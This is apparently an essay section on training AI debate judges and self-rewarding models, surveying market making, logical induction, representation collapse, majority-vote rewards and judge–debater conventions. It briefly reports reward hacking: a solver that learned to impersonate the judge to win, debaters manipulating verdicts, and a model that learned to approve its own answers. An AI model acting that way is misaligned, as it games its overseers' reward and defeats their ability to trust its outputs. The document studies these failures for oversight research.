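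Even when later verdicts are better, training on them mostly saves reading time. The early verdicts can become as good as the final one, but the final one, which decides the debaters' reward, has no later verdict to train on. Debaters also learn to manipulate the final verdict. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and a verdict formed before reading that text might have been a better target than the one formed after it.

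### Market making with and without a human

*AI safety via market making*, a proposal by the researcher Evan Hubinger, uses a person's later belief as the training target. A model $M$ predicts what the person will believe about a question after reading a series of arguments. A second model, $\text{Adv}$, sees the prediction and writes an argument meant to change it as much as possible. $M$ then makes a new prediction, and the two continue until the predictions stop changing. The person then reads all the arguments and gives a probability, which is the target for every prediction $M$ made. After training, developers keep $M$ and discard $\text{Adv}$.

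The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if a claim turns out to be true. Suppose a "yes" share costs 60 cents and a trader has an argument that would move the final probability to 0.9. One dollar buys 1.67 shares, then worth $1.50 on average. If the argument would instead move the probability to 0.3, the trader can buy 2.5 "no" shares at 40 cents each, then worth $1.75 on average. Either way, the trader earns more the further the argument moves the probability from the price.

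Traders can profit from any argument that would move the price, so if it stays at 60 cents, there is probably no such argument left. The price then estimates what the person would believe after hearing all the arguments. Hubinger compares this to a reflective equilibrium, a state in which further reflection would not change someone's mind. He expects it to be closer to a person's considered view than the outcome of an ordinary debate, which covers only the two most convincing positions.

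Even when the final verdict comes from a person whose belief has stopped changing, it can be wrong, as one reader of the post warned. Hubinger acknowledges that there may be deceptive equilibria, in which false arguments convince people more than true ones. The person's belief ties the judge's training to the truth only if it depends on something besides the arguments, such as what the person already knows or can check. If the person knows nothing about the program and can't run it, they will give the same verdict on the same arguments whether or not the program leaks memory.

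If $M$ takes the person's place, even this limited source of outside information disappears. Suppose $M$ gives the claim a probability of 0.6 and ignores everything that $\text{Adv}$ writes. If a person finds the arguments convincing and gives a final verdict of 0.95, $M$ has a squared error of about 0.12 and learns to take such arguments into account. But if $M$ gives the final verdict, that verdict is also 0.6 and the error is zero. The predictions never change, so the procedure stops immediately and reports a stable answer. Hubinger does not recommend this variant, which is an inference from the proposal.

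Hubinger points out a related risk in the original version. A prediction can affect the person's belief, so a model that takes this into account could gain by making the belief easier to predict. He therefore wants $M$ to be myopic, meaning it minimizes its error at each step without planning ahead, and to predict as if its predictions had no effect. When $M$ gives the final verdict, it can influence that verdict without planning, because the prediction and the verdict come from the same parameters. An update that reduces the difference between them can change the verdict instead of improving the prediction.

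### Beliefs that equal their expected future values

There is a good reason to want a judge's current verdict to match the one it expects to give later. If a detective knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, she should believe it today. In general, probability theory requires that

$$P(S) = P(S \mid e)\,P(e) + P(S \mid \text{not } e)\,P(\text{not } e)$$

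where $S$ is the claim that Scarlet is guilty and $e$ is a piece of evidence that may turn up. Suppose the detective thinks the evidence is as likely to appear as not, and that her probability would then be 0.9, or 0.5 if it did not appear. Her probability today should be 0.7.

A detective can meet this condition and still be wrong, because the calculation comes out the same whether Scarlet is guilty or innocent. A detective whose belief stays at 0.7 forever also meets it. The judge trained on its own sampled verdicts met it too, although it drifted towards certainty for one debater regardless of which one was right.

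Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute show in *Logical Induction* (2016) how beliefs can have this property and also become accurate. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The prices must satisfy the logical induction criterion, which roughly means that no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can earn unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

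The algorithm runs alongside a slow process that produces proofs one after another. Suppose an efficient program can list an endless series of provable statements whose proofs each take a very long time to find. If the statements' prices stayed low, a trader could keep buying shares and collect $1 for each as the proofs arrived. To prevent this, the prices of new statements in the series have to approach $1 long before their proofs appear.

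Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm learns to make its current probabilities match those it expects to have later. They also prove a form of self-trust. Roughly, if the algorithm learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 95%, it would give the statement at least about 95% right away. The guarantee has exceptions for statements about the algorithm's own future probabilities, such as a statement that is true only if the algorithm will later give it a low probability.

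The algorithm can trust its later beliefs because it will have seen more proofs by then. The proofs tie its beliefs to the facts, since the process would produce a different theorem if the fact were different. If proofs can never settle a statement, the algorithm's probability approaches a value strictly between 0 and 1, so it never becomes certain. A judge that trains on its own verdicts has no proofs to correct it, and it can become certain of a claim that nothing has settled.

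Agreement with expected future beliefs is a consequence of the logical induction criterion. A developer who trained a judge only for that agreement would get it without the proofs that make it informative. The logical induction algorithm isn't practical either, because it uses computing resources very inefficiently and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. It could have absurd beliefs on the 23rd day and still satisfy the criterion.

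### Constant solutions in representation learning

Some methods train a network on its own outputs without any reward and still learn good representations, which are lists of numbers that summarize an input such as a photograph. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) connect these methods with temporal-difference learning in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. In both, a network learns to predict its own output at the next step, but in temporal-difference learning the target also includes a reward from the environment. Without the reward, a network can reach zero error by giving every input the same representation.

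Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, found that this often doesn't happen. Their method, BYOL, makes two altered versions of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. An online network learns to predict how a target network represents the other version. The target network's parameters $\xi$ slowly follow those of the online network, $\theta$:

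$$\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta$$

with $\tau$ starting at 0.996. Grill and colleagues took the idea of a slowly changing target from reinforcement learning, where it stabilizes bootstrapped targets.

They tested the representations on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by freezing the network and training a simple classifier on its representations with correct labels. The classifier named the right category 74.3% of the time. The two networks could have achieved a perfect loss by giving every photograph the same representation, but this never happened in their experiments.

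A training target can be useful even if it contains little information. Grill and colleagues trained a network to predict the outputs of a fixed network with random parameters. A classifier using the trained network's representations reached 18.8% accuracy, compared with 1.4% for one using the random network's. The random network had learned nothing about the photographs, so the gain must have come from the photographs, the alterations made to them and the way networks learn. This gain resembles the early gains of language models that train on their own majority votes.

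Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, simplified the method to a single network, SimSiam, which processes both versions of the photograph. A small extra network, the predictor, uses the representation of one version to predict the representation of the other. Each update treats the second representation as a constant and adjusts the network only through the prediction, a step called stop-gradient. Temporal-difference learning likewise treats the later estimate as a constant when it moves an earlier one towards it.

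With stop-gradient, a classifier trained on SimSiam's representations reached 67.7% accuracy. Without it, the loss quickly fell to its lowest possible value and accuracy dropped to 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories. Because a failed training run with a rising loss could also produce 0.1%, Chen and He checked the representations directly and found that every photograph had the same one. Removing the predictor caused the same collapse, even with stop-gradient.

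Tang and colleagues offer an explanation for a simplified version of the problem. If the predictor always adapts fully to the current representation and training uses stop-gradient, the parts of the representation rotate together while their lengths and the angles between them stay the same, so parts that start out different can't become identical.

Two papers from 2026 confirm that the constant solution remains possible. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, point out that stop-gradient changes the path of training but not the loss, which is still lowest when all representations are equal. They trained networks to match images with learned representations of their categories. Without stop-gradient, accuracy rose quickly and then declined while the loss kept falling. In their simplified model, a small share of examples that the network couldn't classify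 consistently caused the decline.

With stop-gradient, accuracy stayed high for all 200 passes through the data, though Yao and colleagues warn that rare collapses could happen in longer runs. Many debate questions probably resemble those inconsistent examples, since a judge's verdict on them may depend on how well each side happens to argue. If so, a judge could improve at first and collapse later, as some language models have done.

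Hong (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, proves that when a network predicts the next patch of an image, a constant representation gives the lowest possible loss, with or without stop-gradient. Hong also trained small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). The effective rank in the table is a rough measure of how many independent features the network uses to represent a patch. Lower loss is better.

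| Images | Stop-gradient | Loss | Best accuracy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Yes | −0.926 | 87.3% | 17.1 |
| Digits | No | −1.000 | 60.0% | 4.0 |
| Photographs | Yes | −0.958 | 32.2% | 21.0 |
| Photographs | No | −1.000 | 32.7% | 2.1 |

The runs without stop-gradient had a perfect loss but much poorer representations. Accuracy fell by 27 points on the digits but not on the photographs, where a simple classifier on the raw pixels did about as well as any of the networks. The runs were short and used a single random seed, so they are better evidence that the loss is a poor guide to quality than of how much stop-gradient usually helps.

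The update in the three-turn debate also relied on stop-gradient, to move each verdict towards the next one without moving the next one back towards it. If training had also moved each later verdict towards the earlier one, all three would have settled at their average, about 0.57, instead of at 0.8. Neither value depended on whether the claim was true.

Stop-gradient might help a judge keep giving different verdicts on different debates, but those verdicts could all be wrong. Reversing every probability, from $p$ to $1-p$, would leave the judge's loss unchanged, because its early and late verdicts would still differ by the same amounts. The equivalent reversal is harmless in image recognition, because researchers afterwards use correct labels to train a classifier to tell which representations belong to cats and which to dogs. A judge that trains only on its later verdicts never receives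 correct labels.

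## Training the judge to agree with itself

Developers can also compare a judge's verdicts from the same point in training. They can sample several verdicts on the same debate, or check whether its verdicts on a claim and on the claim's denial are consistent. A judge that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once, which makes agreement look like a sign of truth. Researchers first used this idea to search for knowledge inside language models, and later used agreement as a training reward.

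### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a language model knows even when the text it writes is false. A model trained to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions, and one rewarded for answers people like may make errors that people can't detect. Burns and colleagues expected such a model to represent the truth internally anyway, because the truth is useful for many tasks, so they studied its activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text.

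Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes a text $x^+$ that ends in "Yes" and a text $x^-$ that ends in "No". The language model processes both, and a small classifier called a probe converts the activations for each text into a probability $p$ that the text is true. Training changes only the probe. Before training, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't just learn to recognize the last word.

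The probe has no correct answers to learn from. It trains to reduce the average over all questions of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its denial. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the squared minimum adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 for both gives 0.25.

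Burns and colleagues reasoned that a statement and its denial always have opposite truth values, and that few other features of a model's activations are likely to behave this way. They tested the method on six models and ten sets of questions, and its average accuracy was 71.2%, excluding one model that had already trained on most of the questions. When the same models answered directly, with their answers adjusted so that both options came up equally often, accuracy was 67.2%. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers (UnifiedQA) fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

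The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups of answers is the true one. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 to the two texts has the same loss as one that gives 0.1 and 0.9. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one. They also suggested that statements joined by "and" could identify the true group without labels. Joining a claim from each group makes a false statement, which should land in the false group. This would rule out a probe that reverses every answer, but not one that gets only some answers wrong, because any assignment of true and false to unrelated claims can be extended consistently to the statements that combine them.

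### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the loss

A year later, a team mostly from Google DeepMind disputed the claim that few features besides truth would fit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions fits equally well. Let $h(q)$ be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains the letter "k". Then define a probe by

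$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q)$$

The two probabilities are 1 and 0 for some questions and 0 and 1 for the others. They always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero. The probe's answers are exactly the values of $h$.

They also proved a version for imperfect probes, in which any probe can be changed to give any other set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the answers differ, each of the probe's two probabilities $p$ is replaced with $1-p$. The loss stays the same provided the squared minimum is first made symmetrical, so that a pair of probabilities close to 1 adds as much to the loss as a pair close to 0. A probe with a low loss can therefore have any level of accuracy.

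These theorems show only that such probes exist. The probes in these experiments are simple functions of the activations and can't represent every rule, so what they learn depends on which features stand out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones before these words were added, but afterward their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of them sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

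In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert on movie reviews whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion, which the researchers had chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion emphatically. Debate transcripts are full of confident opinions, so a search of this kind might pick out the debater who sounds more authoritative instead of the one who is right.

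Farquhar and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search made similar predictions to principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, without using consistency. Earlier work had found principal component analysis 97 to 98% as effective as contrast-consistent search. Most of the success of contrast-consistent search probably came from comparing paired texts, and little from its loss. Farquhar and colleagues expected later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty telling a model's own knowledge from the views of a character it imitates.

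Researchers went on to use other forms of consistency. The 2025 method for training a Claude assistant without human labels searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, which is a stricter requirement than giving opposite answers to a claim and its denial. Other researchers began to use a model's agreement with itself as a reward.

### Majority voting as a reward

In majority-vote training, the language model itself changes. Shafayat and colleagues had their model attempt each problem 32 times and gave each attempt $y$ the reward

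$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y) = y_{\text{majority}}]$$

where $y_{\text{majority}}$ is the most common final answer. If 20 of the 32 attempts end in the answer 7, those 20 earn 1 and the other 12 earn 0, whether or not 7 is correct. Training uses the difference between each reward and the average of 0.625, so it makes the 20 attempts more likely and the other 12 less likely. If all 32 attempts agree, every difference is zero and the problem has no further effect on the model.

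Their run on about 17,000 competition problems ended with the model giving the same answer to every problem, but other training sets gave better results. After training on 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or on 919 problems from past AIME contests, the model matched the peak accuracy of training on correct answers, within statistical error. Its accuracy on separate competition problems was roughly double that of the untrained model. Even the run on 17,000 problems peaked at about 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached.

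The collapse was abrupt, and the model's outputs moved sharply away from the original model's when accuracy began to fall. Training on MATH also collapsed if it continued for more than two passes through the problems. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when problems are hard, learning to give the same answer to all of them may be easier than learning to solve them.

The model did not collapse when it trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Its attempts at each problem soon agreed with each other, the updates shrank to almost nothing, and accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that a large set of problems causes collapse because it keeps producing new disagreements, and giving the same answer to every problem removes them all.

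They tested three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** They set aside 1% of the problems with their correct answers and stopped when accuracy on these peaked. The peak came at nearly the same step on every test.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority answers of the original model once, before training, and never updated them. Training became much more stable and the results were about as good.
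- **Using easier problems.** They kept only the easiest third, chosen either by the model's true accuracy or by the size of its majority. Neither version collapsed in three passes, and both came close to training with correct answers on the full set.

A debate judge could use all three, but each has a drawback. Stopping early requires some known correct answers as an outside check. Using fixed labels would lose the benefit of a judge that improves. Training only on debates where a large majority of the judge's verdicts already agree would leave out the hard questions that debate is meant for.

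The gains also depend on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried majority voting on Qwen and Llama models, with problems in mathematics and science. Only models that had trained extensively on mathematical text improved. A general model, Qwen2.5-3B, got better at science questions for a while, but after about 500 steps it collapsed to a single output. Rewarding the models for confidence in their answers led to collapse in every case.

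Rahman and colleagues found that the models that failed often wrote reasoning that did not support their answers, even when the answers were correct. They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 43,500 mathematics problems with step-by-step reasoning that led to correct answers, after which the model improved with majority voting. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. The step-by-step reasoning provided outside information, but only before the self-training began.

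### Labels from a rephrased question or a slower copy

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, argue that the collapse happens because the label and the answer come from the same model reading the same text. They tried two ways of separating the label from the answer. In the first, the model answers both the original question and a rephrased version, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. In the second, the labels come from a teacher, a copy of the model whose parameters slowly follow the model's own, like the target network in the image method BYOL. The teacher's updates slow further as training goes on.

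The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, after training on the MATH problems. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the other three tests of competition problems.

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 3.8% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 87.3% | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Majority vote | 79.8% | 89.8% | 49.1% | 15.8% |
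| Labels from rephrased questions | 81.2% | 93.7% | 51.2% | 15.1% |
| Labels from the slow teacher | 80.8% | 92.4% | 53.5% | 14.5% |
| Both | 81.4% | 91.0% | 54.1% | 13.3% |

Both remedies beat plain majority voting on three tests but did worse on AIME, the hardest. The huge gains on GSM8K are hard to interpret. The untrained model did much better on harder problems, so it probably failed many easy ones for reasons such as the format of its answers. More importantly, training stayed stable in runs where other methods without answer keys collapsed.

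Zhang and colleagues say their changes prevent collapse by making trivial solutions harder to reach, but the changes don't rule those solutions out. A model that answers 0 to every question would also answer 0 to every rephrased question, and its teacher would eventually do the same, so a constant answer still earns the full reward.

For a debate judge, the closest equivalent of rephrasing is to swap the debaters and use the verdict on each version as the label for the other. This would not discourage a judge from favouring the longer argument, because the longer argument is still longer after the swap.

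### Why wrong labels on different questions can cancel

Majority voting often works better than the calculation for a single question suggests. If training only made a model surer of its most frequent answers, it couldn't correct the ones that are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the calculation leaves out the most important part of the process, which is that each training step combines the updates from many questions and applies the total to one set of parameters.

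They found that, with 64 to 128 questions per step, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that question. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the answer to its own question, and the damage depends on the combined effect of all the wrong labels in a step.

To analyse this, Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority labels, $G_{\text{mv}}$, with the update that the correct answers would have given, $G_{\text{gold}}$:

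$$G_{\text{mv}} = (1-\beta)\, G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\beta$ is the shrinkage, the fraction of the correct update that is missing. Shrinkage makes a step shorter without changing its direction, much like a lower learning rate. The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, the part of the update at right angles to the correct one. After 20 steps of majority-vote training with a 4-billion-parameter model, shrinkage was 2% and misdirection was 24% of the length of the correct update, so the update pointed about 14 degrees away from the correct one.

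How much misdirection remains depends on whether the errors on different questions point the same way. Let $B$ be the number of questions in a step and $\varepsilon$ the share with wrong labels. Let $\rho_e$ be the average alignment between the errors on different questions, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction, and let $\rho_g$ be the same quantity for the correct updates. If the errors and the correct updates for single questions are equally long, the length of the misdirection relative to the correct update is

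$$R_\perp = \sqrt{\varepsilon\,\frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B-1)\rho_g}}$$

Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to the 0.022 that Wilson and colleagues measured on questions with a correct majority. The formula then gives these values.

| Questions per step | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e = 0$) | Shared errors ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
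| 25,600 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Unrelated errors add up like steps in random directions, so 100 times as many errors produce a total only 10 times as large. Correct updates have a direction in common, so with this many questions their total grows almost in proportion to the number of questions. The total of errors with a common direction grows just as fast, so adding questions never makes them negligible.

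Wilson and colleagues tested five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They recorded the gradient of every response, so they could calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same responses. They compared the directions of two updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Two updates from correct labels on different sets of questions had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each update is specific to its questions. The cosine between updates from majority labels and updates from correct labels was almost as high. After a correction for the random choice of questions, it was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. The errors of the majority labels were about as unrelated to each other as updates from random rewards.

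They then corrupted the correct labels on purpose. If each reward $r$, which is 0 or 1, flips with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value becomes

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon$$

Training uses only the differences between responses to a question, so the added $\varepsilon$, which is the same for every response, cancels out. At a flip rate of 30%, the expected update therefore has the same direction as the correct one and 40% of its length. For comparison, they flipped about the same shares of labels by a rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect responses right. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the cosines with the correct update were as follows.

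| Share of labels flipped | At random | By length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are measurement error. With 30% random flips, the update still pointed in the right direction, but with the same share flipped by length, it pointed slightly away from that direction. Unlike random flips, which push the model in no particular direction, flips by length push it toward the same error on every question.

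Training runs confirmed that learning carries over between questions. Wilson and colleagues looked at 134 hard test problems, nearly all of them absent from the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling the answers would produce by chance. It became wrong on three of the 68 problems where it had been right.

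### What the cancellation does not cover

On 500 test problems, training on majority labels raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. In an earlier comparison, doubling the number of questions per step did not clearly close the gap, so misdirection within single steps probably doesn't explain it.

Errors can also build up across steps. Their total grows with the square root of the number of steps if they are unrelated, and in proportion to the number of steps if they share a direction. Wilson and colleagues followed nine steps and found a small but measurable common direction. Errors from different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for correct updates. The total grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated.

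Their training runs lasted only 26 steps, while the collapses that Shafayat and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues saw came after hundreds. The theory explains why majority voting works at first, but how the collapse begins is still unknown. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail when many questions share the same error, as with widespread misconceptions, or when training repeats the same questions until errors accumulate.

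Their results also suggest that training on fixed labels is slower. Majority labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as labels from the current one, with a correct majority on 33% of problems compared with 35%. But after 20 steps, the original model's labels produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for current labels. Fixed labels probably slow training, but they can't drift along with the model, which would explain why they stabilized the longer runs of Shafayat and colleagues.

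The reward still has no connection to the truth. Errors cancel because the pretrained model's mistakes happen to be unrelated to one another. A model with the opposite pattern, wrong in the same way on many questions and right for unrelated reasons, would learn its errors just as easily, and its reward would also rise.

### A judge trained on its present and past verdicts

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, applied self-agreement directly to a judge. Their judge reads a request and two responses, writes a critique and names the better response. It doesn't hear a debate, but its task is otherwise the same as a debate judge's. A verdict $y$ is −1 for the first response and 1 for the second. At each step the judge gives eight verdicts on a comparison, and the pseudo-label is

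$$\hat y = \text{sgn}\big(\text{average of the eight verdicts} + \text{average of the earlier pseudo-labels}\big)$$

where $\text{sgn}$ is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A verdict earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 if it doesn't, and a label of 0 gives no reward. A matching verdict earns another 0.1 if its critique is among those most similar to the other critiques of the same comparison.

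The earlier labels carry a lot of weight. Suppose a comparison was first labelled 1, for the second response, and on the next pass only two of the eight verdicts favour that response. The verdicts average −0.5, and adding the earlier label gives 0.5, so the new label is again 1. Even if all eight verdicts had favoured the first response, the sum would have been zero and training would have skipped the comparison. A label switches to the other response only after the verdicts have shifted heavily towards it, and this takes more than one pass.

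The table gives average scores on five benchmarks for choosing between two responses. The judge was Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Supervised learning on human labels | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 72.5 |
| Majority vote over current verdicts | 71.7 |
| Present and past verdicts | 72.2 |
| Present and past verdicts, and similar critiques | 73.5 |
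| Current verdicts and similar critiques, no past verdicts | 70.4 |

The self-trained judge did better than the one trained on human labels. Without the past verdicts, though, it scored slightly lower than before training. The same method also beat training on human labels by one to two points with models of 4 and 14 billion parameters and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These margins are small, and Liang and colleagues give no error estimates for the averages.

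The judge trained for four passes through about 12,000 comparisons, or roughly 750 steps of 64 comparisons each. That is longer than some of the majority-vote runs that collapsed. The pseudo-labels' accuracy against human labels rose from 80.25% at the start to 91.5% at step 320. The formula makes labels change so slowly that the method resembles training on fixed labels, which may be the main reason it is stable.

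Liang and colleagues used human labels to choose the training data. They removed every comparison on which all eight of the untrained judge's verdicts matched the human label. This filter doesn't show the judge any correct verdict, and it keeps the comparisons on which the judge was unanimously wrong. But a developer without human labels couldn't have chosen the same data, so the results don't show how well the method works without them.

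Wrong pseudo-labels did little harm. When Liang and colleagues removed all comparisons whose pseudo-labels conflicted with the human labels and retrained, the average score went from 73.5 to 73.3. If the wrong labels had pushed the judge in the same direction, removing them should have helped. This fits the theory of Wilson and colleagues, but the evidence is weak because only about 9.5% of the labels were wrong late in training.

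### Are a judge's errors shared?

Wilson and colleagues studied models that solve mathematics problems. Whether wrong labels would also cancel out for a debate judge depends on whether the judge's errors on different questions share a cause. Neither they nor Liang and colleagues measured this, so the rest of this discussion is inference.

A solver's wrong answers usually differ from problem to problem, but a judge chooses between the same two verdicts every time, so a single habit can make it wrong on many questions. The frozen judge in the Google DeepMind experiment, for example, favoured long critiques. The order of the responses also affects verdicts. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter judge of Liang and colleagues scored 78.6 on one benchmark, but only 69.7 when it had to give the right verdict in both orders.

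Suppose a judge hears 100 debates and the side with the longer argument is right in 50 of them. In every debate, the judge sides with the longer argument 60% of the time. Majority voting then labels the longer argument as correct in all 100 debates, and every update strengthens the same preference. With correct labels, 50 updates would strengthen it and 50 would weaken it, so they would roughly cancel. After enough majority-vote training, the judge always picks the longer argument, so it agrees with itself perfectly but is right only half the time. More debates per step would not help, because every error favors the longer argument.

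Such a habit does harm only where it decides the majority verdict. Suppose the judge instead follows the evidence in 90 debates, and length decides the verdict in only 10. Most labels are then right, and training on them should teach the judge to rely more on evidence and less on length. Something like this may have happened in Liang and colleagues' experiments, where self-training made the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses. On two benchmarks that required the right verdict in both orders, the 4-billion-parameter judge's average score rose from 59.9 to 65.2, compared with 61.3 after training on human labels.

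The problem is worse on hard questions, because the judge has less evidence it can assess and decides more of its verdicts by habit. These are also the questions for which developers would most want to use debate.

Wilson and colleagues took an existing reward model, which scores responses much as a judge does, and computed the update its scores would give a solver. This update had a cosine of 0.98 with the correct one, an angle of about 11 degrees, while a reward for length alone gave −0.42. The reward model's preferences did little harm in a single step, but its errors on different questions were much more aligned than those of random rewards, at 0.054 compared with about 0.001. A larger batch would not remove such a deviation, which could grow in proportion to the number of steps. If the judge were also trained on these scores, it would learn from the same errors.

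Debaters could also create shared errors that the judge did not make at first. Liang and colleagues used comparisons from a fixed dataset, so their training did not search for the judge's weaknesses, as training a debater against a judge does. A trick that works on one question will often work on others. The solver that impersonated the judge in the Google DeepMind experiment eventually did so in nearly all of its solutions. Wrong verdicts won by such a trick have the same cause, so if they became training labels, their errors would add up instead of cancelling. The language model that graded its own answers and learned to approve almost everything is an extreme example of an error shared by every question. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes the general pattern that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors and exploitation as they depend less on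 independent evidence.

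## Self-fulfilling conventions between judge and debaters

An error that a judge makes on many questions can become stable because the debaters adapt to it. If a judge tends to side with long arguments, debaters win more often by writing them. Most winning arguments are then long, so a judge that learns from past winners has a reason to keep siding with them. Neither the judge nor the debaters gain by changing alone, even if long arguments are no more likely to be right.

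### Conventions and coordination games

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of such arrangements in his 1969 book *Convention*. He defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it, when they would have followed some alternative if they had expected others to follow that instead. For example, drivers keep left in some countries and right in others. Either rule works, and each driver follows the one they expect other drivers to follow. Game theorists call such a situation a coordination game. It has more than one Nash equilibrium, and a player's best choice depends on what the others do.

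In a simplified debate, the first speaker answers a question and the second disputes the answer. The first speaker can show the steps behind its answer or only assert it. The judge can check steps, ruling for the first speaker only if it shows steps that seem correct, or it can trust the first speaker and rule for it every time. Suppose the first speaker is right 80% of the time, a judge that checks steps rules correctly 95% of the time, and writing out the steps lowers the speaker's score by 0.1, perhaps through a penalty on length. In each cell, the first number is the judge's accuracy and the second is the first speaker's score, which is its share of wins minus any deduction.

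| | First speaker shows steps | First speaker asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge checks steps | 0.95, 0.67 | 0.20, 0 |
| Judge trusts the first speaker | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.80, 1.00 |

In two conventions, neither the judge nor the speaker gains by switching alone. In the first, the judge checks and the speaker shows its steps. If the judge stopped checking, its accuracy would fall from 0.95 to 0.80, and if the speaker stopped showing its steps, it would never win. In the second, the judge trusts the speaker, and the speaker asserts its claim without steps. If the judge began to check, it would find no steps and rule against a speaker that is usually right, so its accuracy would fall from 0.80 to 0.20. If the speaker began to show its steps, it would spend effort on them and win no more often.

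This judge is rewarded only for being right, but it can still get stuck in the worse equilibrium. Checking is more accurate than trusting only if the speaker shows its steps more than 80% of the time. If the speaker shows them half the time at the start of training, a checking judge is right in 57.5% of debates and a trusting one in 80%, so the judge learns to trust. The speaker gains from showing its steps as long as the judge checks more than 13% of the time. The outcome therefore depends on where the two start and which learns faster.

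Lewis used a stricter test, under which an equilibrium can sustain a convention only if no player would have been better off if any one player, themselves or another, had acted differently. The trusting equilibrium passes this test, but the checking equilibrium fails because a speaker that shows its steps would be better off if the judge stopped checking them.

Training a judge on its own verdicts makes it harder to keep the good equilibrium, in which the judge checks the debaters' steps. If training rewards self-agreement, a judge that always trusts the first speaker gets full reward, while one that checks steps gets slightly less because it sometimes changes its mind. The only stable outcome left is for the speaker to make claims and the judge to believe them.

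### How a preference for long arguments takes hold

Conventions can also form gradually, without either player choosing between fixed strategies. Suppose a judge hears 100 debates in each round. In every debate, exactly one side is right and one side's argument is longer. In round 1 the judge recognizes the right side in 80 debates. It can't follow the other 20, so in those it sides with the longer argument.

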